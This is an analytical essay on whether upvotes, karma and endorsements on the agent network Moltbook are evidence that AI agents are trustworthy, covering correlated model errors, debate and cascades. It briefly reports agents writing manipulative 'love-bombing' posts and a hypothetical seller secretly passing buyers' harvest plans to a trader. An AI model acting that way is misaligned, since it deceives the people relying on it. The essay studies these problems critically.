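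The same study finds that upvotes grow more slowly than discussion. Average upvotes rise roughly as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a thread with ten times the comments gets about six times the upvotes. On Reddit the two grow roughly in proportion. De Marzo and his co-authors tested whether downvotes, the author's standing, the timing of the data collection or argumentative threads could explain the gap, and none did. The cause remains unknown, but the number of comments is clearly a poor measure of approval. If the rainfall seller's posts attract long discussions, the cooperative's agent should not count the comments as votes.

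Subject matter also affects popularity. Wieczorek studied 357 posts about science and research and found that agents responded well to reflections on the consciousness, existence and ethics of AI agents, and less well to posts about human culture. An agent selling rainfall data there could gain more upvotes by writing an essay about its own memory than by providing accurate figures for a year.

### Karma, followers and trust

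A few agents hold almost all the karma. The median agent has 1 point, while the average is 29. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of concentration, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one party has nearly everything. Zerhoudi and colleagues give karma's Gini coefficient as 0.966 in one passage and 0.935 in others. Their tables don't show which is right, but both figures are very high.

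The agent with the most karma had about 235,000 points and only four posts. No post in the data received more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have earned it at most about 31,000 points. Unless its comments received a very large number of upvotes, most of its karma did not come from recorded votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that somebody allocated karma to such accounts from outside. Across all agents, they find almost no correlation between karma and activity, which they report as 0.050 in the text and 0.089 in a figure caption.

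Ting and colleagues view karma much more favourably. They had an AI agent collect data from the site, but access limits restricted the sample to 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. In this sample, karma and follower counts correlated at 0.43, which they read as confirming that karma is "a robust indicator of agent-native trust". Zerhoudi and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.001 between the same two measures.

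Both figures could be correct for their own samples. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at profiles from across the site, most with hardly any karma and a handful with enormous amounts. Ting and colleagues looked at a much smaller set of agents whose posts their collector could retrieve. Ting and colleagues used Pearson's correlation coefficient, which gives extreme values great weight because it squares distances from the average. An agent 235,000 points above the average adds as much to the variation in karma as 5.5 million agents that are each 100 points above it. If Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same coefficient, a few accounts with that much karma but ordinary followings could hide a real relationship among the rest. De Marzo and his co-authors used rank correlations, which limit this effect, and found that upvotes correlate with both karma (0.48) and followers (0.46). Measures of popularity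 on Moltbook therefore probably tend to rise together.

A correlation between popularity signals, such as upvotes and followers, would not make any of them a measure of trustworthiness. Suppose the site displayed a random tenth of its agents more prominently. Those agents would collect more upvotes and followers, so the two counts would be correlated even though the agents were no more honest than any others. Arriving early may have a similar effect. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Let There Be Claws* that accounts that joined early in the first twelve days had gathered far more upvotes than later ones, though the comparison did not correct for the extra time. A correlation of zero would not rule out that one of the signals measures trustworthiness, since agents might award karma for reliability and follow one another for entertainment.

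Ting and colleagues describe karma as representing the "reliability" and "helpfulness" of an agent's contributions, so their conclusion is partly built into their definition. Testing the conclusion requires a measure of quality that is not based on votes or followers.

In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) had a language model score about three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook against a written rubric. An agent's average score barely correlated with its upvotes (0.03) or its karma (0.02). Median karma was 117 for agents with low scores and 116 for agents with high scores. A different model rated 3,306 of the comments and largely agreed with the first (a correlation of 0.85), so the scores were not peculiar to one model.

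Three comments give a noisy estimate of an agent's quality, and noise pulls correlations towards zero, but noise is unlikely to explain correlations this low. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the score's reliability, so even a poor reliability of 0.25 would raise 0.03 only to 0.06.

A more serious limitation is that the model judged only comments, while about 79% of the upvotes that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted went to posts. An agent could write careful posts and careless comments. The model also did not check whether the agents kept promises or did paid work properly. The low-scoring comments mostly suffered from weak reasoning and little effort, not bad faith. The study is good evidence that karma does not identify agents that write thoughtful comments, but only indirect evidence about which agents are safe to pay.

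### Whether bad conduct costs approval

Votes can warn buyers only if agents sometimes downvote. Downvotes made up 0.6% of the votes on posts in the Passau data, while Zerhoudi and colleagues put the usual share on Reddit at 10% to 20%. De Marzo and his co-authors found a share of 0.31% among 13.5 million votes over the longer period, so agents did not develop the habit later.

Agents rarely downvote even openly harmful material. Zerhoudi and colleagues used an automatic classifier to label posts and comments as safe, edgy, toxic, manipulative or malicious. The ten authors with the most items in the last three categories received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, and one author received 165 of those downvotes.

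These upvotes are a weaker endorsement than they seem. The study's percentages imply that the ten authors wrote about 276,000 items, with an average of only 0.3 upvotes per item. Their totals were large mainly because they wrote so much. A buyer who looked at the total would see thousands of upvotes and almost no objections.

Agents could also show disapproval by leaving, but a cumulative count does not fall when supporters lose interest. Many voters may no longer be running. Of the agents with at least five recorded actions, 93% took their last one more than two days before the 40-day study ended. If the rainfall seller's gauges broke in June, upvotes from agents that stopped running in February would still be on its profile.

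Approval may also change an agent's behaviour. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents through the first month and identified each one's most upvoted post. Among agents with the highest karma, about 60% of posts came after that peak, which Feng and colleagues interpret as a response to reward. For agents in the middle of the karma ranking, the share was about 35%. The study has no comparison group, and continued posting could instead explain the high karma, since an agent that keeps posting has more opportunities to earn it.

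Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with the personas in their profiles. Of the 9,214 agents they could test, 71% moved further from their stated persona after their most upvoted post. Average similarity between posts and personas, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Part of this drop may be due to the passage of time, because agents in the same study drifted from their personas during their first week regardless of the votes they received.

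*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared agents' next posts with their earlier successes and failures, and found that the new posts were no closer to the successes than chance would predict. If Feng and colleagues are right, the seller has changed since it earned many of its upvotes. Losing upvotes would do little to correct a seller whose work got worse if the other study is right. Neither result gives the cooperative a reason to expect votes to keep a seller reliable.

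### Chances to catch a cheat

The argument from scrutiny does not need agents to vote carefully. It needs only a few of them to notice cheating and say so. Let *p* be the chance that any one onlooker detects a dishonest seller's cheating and reports it where the buyer will find it. If onlookers act independently and honest sellers attract no such reports, a dishonest seller with *n* onlookers escapes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is then

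1/(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 2,300 onlookers has an independent one in 1,000 chance of exposing a cheat, a clean record is about 10 times as likely for an honest agent as for a cheat, which is strong evidence of honesty. If the chance is one in 100,000, the ratio is about 1.02, and the clean record is almost no evidence of honesty. A large audience is valuable only if some of its members are able and willing to expose a cheat.

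Agents on Moltbook sometimes object to misconduct publicly. In the platform's first month, 57% of posts were automated messages for mbc-20, a system for creating and trading tokens within Moltbook. Feng and colleagues searched communities unrelated to such tokens and found 886 posts discussing these messages, 305 of which were complaints. A buyer who searched for complaints would have found them, although the vote totals gave little sign of trouble. The cooperative's agent is therefore likely to learn more by searching for the seller's name alongside words such as "wrong" or "refund" than by looking at the number of upvotes.

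Anyone who opens the page can see spam, but an onlooker can expose false rainfall readings only by buying the data and comparing it with a gauge. If 2,300 agents upvoted the seller's posts and five of them bought readings, the relevant sample size is five. A little-known seller with 50 customers who own gauges has faced much more scrutiny.

### What would make an upvote informative

An upvote would give the cooperative better evidence of a seller's accuracy if only buyers could cast it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of buyers upvote a seller whose readings are accurate and 20% upvote a seller whose readings are inaccurate. An upvote from one randomly chosen buyer then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise the cooperative's confidence that the readings are accurate from 70% to about 88%.

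A missing upvote is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 40/80, or 0.5, so the agent needs to know how many buyers could have voted. If the seller has 4,000 buyers, 2,300 upvotes is 58% of them, close to what accurate readings would earn. If it has 11,000 buyers, the same 2,300 upvotes is 21%, which is what the agent should expect from a bad seller. The agent also needs the dates of the votes so it can ignore any cast before the seller changed its equipment or language model.

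Moltbook's public data are not enough for this calculation. Price and colleagues note that the site's interface shows vote totals but not who voted. The cooperative's agent therefore cannot tell which votes came from buyers, or check whether those buyers had any way to test what they bought.

Buyers' votes mostly measure competence, even when an agent has perfect information about them. Buyers can check rainfall figures against a gauge, but they cannot see whether the seller shares their harvest plans with a grain trader. If their readings are equally accurate, a seller that shares the plans and one that doesn't will both get upvotes from 60% of their buyers. Each upvote therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 for this kind of honesty, so even 2,300 upvotes are no evidence of it.

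Popular sellers could even be less trustworthy than others, because a seller that profits from betraying its customers earns more from each one and so has more reason to court them. Being likeable can also be a form of manipulation. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a labelling scheme that counts "love-bombing", or winning someone over with excessive affection, as manipulative, along with appeals to fear and demands for obedience. Their classifier labelled 38% of posts and comments about agents' identity and consciousness as manipulative, the highest share for any subject. Wieczorek found that agents received this kind of self-reflection well.

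## Independence of endorsements

One endorsement from a buyer with a rain gauge is some evidence that the rainfall seller's readings are accurate. How much more evidence forty such endorsements provide depends on whether the buyers could all have made the same mistake.

### Why numbers can be evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how a group of mediocre judges can be reliable. Suppose eleven agents each judge whether the seller's readings are accurate, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are. If they judge independently, the probability of this is the sum, for *k* from 6 to 11, of

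C(11, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* agents out of eleven. The sum is about 75%. With 101 such agents, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because it becomes very unlikely that enough separate mistakes fall on the same side to outvote the correct answers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists the assumptions of Condorcet's theorem. The group chooses between two answers, one of which is correct regardless of what the judges think. Every judge has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, larger groups do worse, and eleven judges reach a correct majority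 only about 25% of the time.

These are averages over all possible votes. A buyer who has seen the vote can get a better estimate from the margin. If each judge is right with probability *p*, a vote in favour has a likelihood ratio of *p*/(1 − *p*) and a vote against has the inverse, so opposing votes cancel in pairs and a margin of *d* votes has a combined ratio of (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵈ. For eleven judges who are each right 60% of the time, a 6–5 vote has a ratio of 1.5, the same as one judge's opinion, while an 11–0 vote has a ratio of about 86. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives an example in which 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time give the correct answer about 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8–6.

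### The effective number of sources

Judges who never communicate can still make the same mistakes when common causes influence their judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat.

Suppose that 1,000 agents all judge rainfall sellers against the same public radar map. For 80% of sellers the map is good, and each agent is right 70% of the time. For the other 20%, hills distort the map, and each agent is right only 20% of the time. Each agent is then right 60% of the time overall, as in Condorcet's example. But the majority is almost certain to be right when the map is good and almost certain to be wrong when it is distorted, so it is right about 80% of the time. Adding more agents who use the same map would not improve on that.

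The agents' remaining mistakes are independent within both the good maps and the distorted ones, but the theorem applies only to the good maps. With a distorted map, each agent is right less than half the time, which violates the theorem's assumption of competence.

The usual measure of how far judges succeed and fail together is the correlation *ρ* between their results. It is 0 if knowing that one judge was right does not help predict whether another was, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it to work out how many independent voters a correlated group is worth. If a correct vote counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, the average of *n* independent votes has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If each pair of votes has correlation *ρ*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. The number of independent votes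 that would have this larger variance is

effective number of sources = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

A thousand agents whose correctness correlates at 0.1 are therefore worth 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.1) = 1,000/100.9, or about ten.

| Agents | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

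As the group grows, the effective number of independent endorsements approaches 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between endorsements. If *ρ* is 0.4, endorsements from a million agents are about as informative as 2.5 independent ones.

The effective number is a useful rough guide to how reliable a majority is, but it does not fully determine it. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, points out that even for three voters, correlations between pairs do not determine the majority's reliability. In the radar example, *ρ* is one sixth and the effective number is about six. The majority in that example is right 80% of the time, whereas a majority of independent judges with 60% accuracy would be right 68% of the time with five judges and 71% with seven.

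### Why similar agents err together

Two agents that run the same language model learned from the same text and have the same gaps in their knowledge, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between errors by agents running the same model, across four model families. The average was 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral model. Ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone (70.2%).

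Using models from different companies adds less independence than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

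Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than it appeared. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong about 0.02% of the time when they all agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

Some of this agreement may reflect defensible readings of ambiguous sentences rather than error, since Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people. But ambiguity cannot explain most of the result. On the 179 questions where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. This estimate may be too high, since it assumes that people's answers to a given question are independent.

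Other studies also find that models tend to choose the same wrong answer:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. No public information links the two models.

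The second study also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. As AI models improve, a second endorser may therefore become less useful even though each endorser is more accurate.

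A buyer can reduce shared mistakes by finding endorsers that are more accurate or endorsers that differ more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for comparing the two. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

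Suppose two models each accept false claims 10% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both then accept a false claim 4.2% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%, but so does reducing both error rates to 8% with the correlation still at 0.36.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations within and across model families, using 15 open models and reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the activations, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A buyer that checks only whether its endorsers come from different companies therefore learns very little about their independence.

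They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The buyer asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. Two models that accept both claims must share an error. The cooperative's agent could ask each model whether the seller's readings run above the true rainfall, and then whether they do not. This test misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject its opposite. These cases are more dangerous because the models appear knowledgeable.

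The buyer's own agent may share the endorsers' weakness. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt another source's error more often when it matches an answer they already find plausible. If the cooperative's agent runs the same model as the 40 reviewers, it is likely to find their shared mistakes convincing.

### Followers and leaders

Endorsers can also agree because some of them rely on others. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice should side with whichever of two rival experts has more supporters. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and argues that their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's opinion.

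Suppose a leading reviewer endorses the rainfall seller, and a follower then does the same. The likelihood ratio of the two endorsements is the product of two ratios:

[P(leader endorses | accurate) / P(leader endorses | inaccurate)] × [P(follower agrees | leader endorses, accurate) / P(follower agrees | leader endorses, inaccurate)]

The first ratio is the value of the leader's endorsement, and the second is what the follower adds. A blind follower always agrees, so the second ratio is 1/1. The ratio is also 1 (0.8/0.8) if the follower agrees with the leader 80% of the time whether or not the readings are accurate. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

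The second agent's endorsement adds evidence only if that agent is more likely to agree when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. The second agent could check the seller's readings against its own gauge, or it could start from the leader's report and look for faults, such as a gauge under a tree. If it agrees 90% of the time when the seller is accurate and 60% of the time when the leader has been fooled, its agreement multiplies the odds that the seller is accurate by 1.5.

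A small group can therefore outweigh a larger one. Goldman says he would not tell a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists, partly because he assumes creationists depend more on their opinion leaders. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that people could treat experts as independent until they had evidence otherwise. Goldman replied that this is a poor default, because experts in one field are very often influenced by the same third party. It is an even worse default for agents, because many of them run the same few models.

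The philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey object that followers can add weight if they chose their source with discernment. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, trace Coady's criticisms to works from 2006 and 2012. According to the Danny Reviews page on *What to Believe Now*, Coady's book on applied epistemology, he weighs experts' lack of independence against the strength of their evaluation of one another. On this view, a reviewer's large following among competent agents is itself a reason to trust the reviewer.

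Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains Lackey's view with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth. If Chad checked Beth's working before copying, their shared answer has passed a check that Anna's has not. If he only made sure that Beth was good at logic, his copying is still some evidence that she is. Lackey accepts that Chad adds nothing if he copied blindly, but she attributes this to his forming beliefs irrationally, not to his dependence on Beth.

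Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies anyone else. Dawn judges a chick's sex by its head movements, while millions of other people judge by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either one. If Dawn says a chick is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should be about 50% confident in each answer, because the disagreement is between two methods. Agents that run the same model are in much the same position as the millions.

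Barnett proposes asking whether the buyer could have predicted that two agents would agree. If their agreement was certain in advance, their shared opinion is worth no more than one agent's opinion. If it was predictable but not certain, the test needs some care, because two very accurate agents also agree predictably. The buyer then has to ask Goldman's question of whether the second agent would still have agreed if the first had been wrong.

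Goldman's formula still holds despite these objections, since discerning followers are those whose ratio is above 1. Coady and Lackey add that a follower can provide evidence about the leader without ever examining the seller. However, the value of such followers has a limit. Suppose the leading reviewer is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful reviewer endorses 90% of accurate sellers and 10% of inaccurate ones, while a careless reviewer endorses half of each. The leader's endorsement alone then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Suppose also that other agents vet reviewers independently, and that each has an 80% chance of following a careful reviewer and a 20% chance of following a careless one. One follower raises the ratio to 4.6 and three raise it to 8.4, but no number of followers can raise it above 9, the ratio for a reviewer known to be careful.

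A reviewer's followers cannot raise the likelihood ratio of its endorsement above 9, however many there are. They are at most evidence that the reviewer is careful, and a careful reviewer's endorsement has a ratio of 0.9/0.1. A second careful reviewer who tested the seller separately would raise the combined ratio to 81. Followers that chose the reviewer because it already had many followers add even less evidence, since they may only be copying earlier followers.

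The cooperative's agent sees the 40 reviews but not how the reviewers reached them, so it has to infer who copied whom, which is difficult when a language model has reworded the copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that a text-similarity detector never recognised news articles that a model had rewritten. Checking whether a report added new names or quotations worked better. In one test, this check reduced the share of reworded false stories that a model judge accepted from 67% to 41%. But the check recognised only 17% of ordinary articles that drew on the same source, and a dishonest author could get past it by inventing details.

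An agent can also discount reports from a shared source too much. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) included cases where three reports had the same source label but erred independently, so each deserved some weight. In all 744 of these cases, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave essentially the answer that one report per source would support. An agent that counted the weather company's 1,000 gauges as one report would discard nearly all the measurements.

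### When agents confer first

Some systems have agents discuss a question until they agree, in the hope that they will correct one another's mistakes. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel et al., 2026) notes that interaction can add to the correlation agents already have from sharing a model.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues measured how much independence agents lose in this way in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026). Their benchmark, MAD Bench, has 2,400 questions, split equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral values, and safety. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. They tested three small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In each debate, three copies of the same model answered separately, then read one another's responses and answered again, for three rounds.

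Debating agents also get more time to think, which could change their answers by itself. To control for this, Batra and colleagues had the same agents reflect alone on the same questions for the same number of rounds, seeing only their own earlier responses.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in majority accuracy, debate compared with the first vote (percentage points) | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
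| Change in unanimous wrong answers, debate compared with reflection (percentage points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Effective voters after three rounds of debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Effective voters after three rounds of reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |

Debate made the majority answer slightly more accurate, though Llama's gain was too small to distinguish from zero. It also made unanimous errors more common with every model. For Llama, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer to 19.2% of the questions after debate, compared with 11.8% after reflection.

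The agents continued for twelve rounds on a subset of 600 questions. On questions that had reference answers and had initially divided the agents, three debating agents ended up equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, which implies a correlation of at least 0.9. Three agents that reflected alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. This comparison somewhat overstates the reflecting agents' independence because it leaves out questions where all three started with the same mistake. The three-round figures in the table include those questions and show a smaller gap.

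When debating agents began with a 2–1 split and ended in agreement, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. When the initial majority was wrong, including when the first vote was unanimous, all three agents endorsed that wrong answer at the end of 76% of Qwen and Llama debates, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama under reflection.

The debaters did not become worse judges, so a buyer can reasonably use their answer, but it should count that answer as about one opinion, however many debaters endorse it. After twelve rounds, the Qwen agents agreed on 99.3% of the 600 questions, so their agreement was very little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment did not test larger models or groups of different models, which might keep more of their independence. A buyer that wants several opinions can record each agent's answer before any of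 them sees the others', to preserve whatever independence they have.

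## Herding on visible counts

Agents that never exchange messages can still lose their independence if each sees how many others have endorsed a seller. Herding means following others' visible choices instead of one's own judgment. It can produce a cascade, in which each new choice adds to the count but provides little or no new evidence. If the rainfall seller's 2,300 upvotes came from a cascade, they may reflect the opinions of only two or three early voters.

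### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that cascades can arise among people who reason correctly and have no wish to conform. In the model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private clue about its value and sees the earlier decisions, but not the clues behind them.

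Suppose agents take turns deciding whether to endorse the rainfall seller, and accurate and inaccurate sellers are equally common. Each agent privately checks the seller's readings against its own gauge, and this test is right two times in three. An agent endorses the seller if the evidence shows that the seller is probably accurate, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Suppose the seller is in fact accurate. The first agent has only its own test to go on, so it endorses with probability 2/3. The second agent can infer the first one's test result from its choice. If the first endorsed and the second also got a good result, the second endorses. If the second got a bad result, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin. The probability that both endorse is therefore

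2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9

By the same reasoning, both reject with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9, and they disagree in the remaining 2/9 of cases. For an inaccurate seller, the probabilities of two endorsements and two rejections are swapped.

| First two choices | Probability if accurate | Probability if inaccurate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both endorse | 5/9 | 2/9 | 2.5 |
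| They split | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1 |
| Both reject | 2/9 | 5/9 | 0.4 |

If the first two agents endorsed, the third starts with odds of 2.5 that the seller is accurate. A bad test result halves the odds to 1.25, which is still above 1, so the third agent endorses whatever its own test shows. Later agents know they can't infer its test result from its choice, so each starts with the same odds of 2.5 and also endorses. After two agents, a correct cascade has begun with probability 5/9 and a wrong one with probability 2/9.

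If the first two agents split, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first was. This repeats with each new pair until one agrees, which starts a cascade. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten agents is (2/9)⁵, or about 1 in 1,800. A pair that agrees is two and a half times as likely to be right as wrong, so the crowd ends up wrong 2 times in 7.

A crowd of any size is therefore right about 71% of the time, hardly better than one agent with one test (67%). If eleven agents each voted on their own test alone, their majority would be right 88% of the time. More accurate tests help, but most of the information from them still goes unused in a cascade.

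| Accuracy of one agent's test | Accuracy of a cascade of any length | Accuracy of a majority of 11 independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 75% |
| 67% | 71% | 88% |
| 80% | 86% | 99% |
| 90% | 94% | over 99.9% |

A cascade can start even if the agents don't see the full history. Bikhchandani and his co-authors point out that the number of adoptions minus the number of rejections is enough, which is what a site shows when it subtracts downvotes from upvotes. In this example a cascade starts as soon as the score reaches 2, so a score of 2,300 is no stronger evidence than a score of 2.

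A respected reviewer who goes first can make the crowd slightly less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that the first agent's test is right 70% of the time, while the others' tests are still right 67% of the time. The second agent now follows the first even when its own test disagrees, because the first test's 7-to-3 odds of being right outweigh its own test's 2-to-1 odds. The cascade starts at once, and the crowd is right 70% of the time instead of 71%.

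### How a cascade ends

Because a cascade contains so little information, a small amount of new information can break it. Suppose somebody publishes a bad test result that is as reliable as any one agent's own test. The odds fall from 2.5 to 1.25, and the next agent's test matters again, since another bad result would lower the odds to 0.625. The cooperative could therefore learn more from a published gauge comparison than from the next thousand upvotes.

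Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate how much such releases help when each private clue is right 75% of the time. Without public information, when the thousandth person decides, the crowd is in the correct cascade 81% of the time. One public release per thousand people, on average, raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. If each person could see all the earlier clues instead of just the choices, evidence would keep accumulating, and enough contrary clues would change the crowd's behaviour. For the same reason, a review that includes its gauge readings is more useful than an upvote.

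They describe a possible real case in a New Mexico village, where farmers began planting a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old variety. The share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949, after the villagers decided it tasted worse.

### Music Lab

The model assumes that everyone makes full use of earlier choices. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website called Music Lab to find out how real people respond to visible counts. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

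Some participants couldn't see other people's choices, so their downloads measured each song's appeal. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. In one experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in another, they appeared in a list with the most downloaded song at the top.

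Visible counts made popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. The effect was larger with the ranked list. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reports that the Gini coefficient of the songs' download shares in that experiment was 0.20 without counts and 0.51 with them. A song's share of downloads differed by an average of 1.27 percentage points between worlds that saw counts and 0.4 points between groups that did not. These differences are large because the average share is only 2.1%.

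Appeal still mattered, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. A high count in one world was therefore some evidence of appeal, but poor evidence that the song was better than one with a moderately lower count.

Krumme and colleagues found that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A simulation built on this assumption closely reproduced the inequality and unpredictability of the original experiments. It also showed a benefit of visible counts. People downloaded about 39 songs for every 100 they listened to in a typical ranked world, but 51 in a simulated run of 100,000 listens, because the counts increasingly led listeners to better songs.

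If the rainfall seller's customers behave like these listeners, the share of trial users who subscribe is better evidence than the number of subscribers, because an early lead may bring the seller more trials but will not make trial users more likely to subscribe.

### False starts

Music Lab's early leaders probably had some merit, so the experiment does not show what happens when the initial count is arbitrary. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested this on a news site similar to Reddit. The researchers randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Random assignment was necessary because a high score on an ordinary comment may come from its quality, herding or both.

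An artificial upvote made later users 32% more likely to rate a comment positively and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended to correct artificial downvotes. The added votes contained no information about the comments, so the increase in ratings was pure error. On a site where people behave this way, chance early votes can explain a high score more easily than a low one.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the download counts in an experiment with the Music Lab songs. After a start-up period, they gave the most popular song the count and position of the least popular, the second most popular those of the second least popular, and so on. The false counts weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, so the false counts harmed the whole market, not only the songs that lost their places.

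### Whether crowds correct themselves

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed several of these experiments and found that human crowds usually recover. In his analysis, an inferior option can keep its share only if the next person's probability of choosing it is at least as high as that share. If 90% of earlier people chose it but the next person has only a 77% chance of doing so, its share will fall, and the smaller majority will then persuade fewer people.

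In a laboratory test of the cascade model, participants took turns guessing which of two urns a coloured ball came from, after seeing all the earlier guesses. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of participants also guessed wrong, and when about 64% were wrong, 57% did. Participants gave their own ball more weight than is optimal under the model. This sometimes cost them money, since they were paid for correct guesses, but it gave later participants more information.

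In 15 of the 16 worlds in the original Music Lab data, popularity matched appeal more closely in the second half of the downloads than in the first. After the inversion, every better song that had swapped counts with a worse one regained some of its lost share. The original favourite was already level with or ahead of its replacement among the later participants.

Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment long enough to see whether the recovery would finish. He asked 5,068 people to make seven choices, each between two options, such as pictures, pieces of music or environmental proposals. He showed some of them counts that falsely put the less appealing option ahead by about 93% to 7%. In all seven cases, the more appealing option eventually won a stable majority.

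A buyer may have to decide long before then, though. If an inferior seller leads by 110 votes and later voters split 60 to 40 against it, the lead takes about 550 more votes to disappear. Also, the "better" option here means only the one most people would choose without seeing any counts. If most buyers would independently prefer a seller that secretly sells their harvest plans, the correction will restore that seller's lead.

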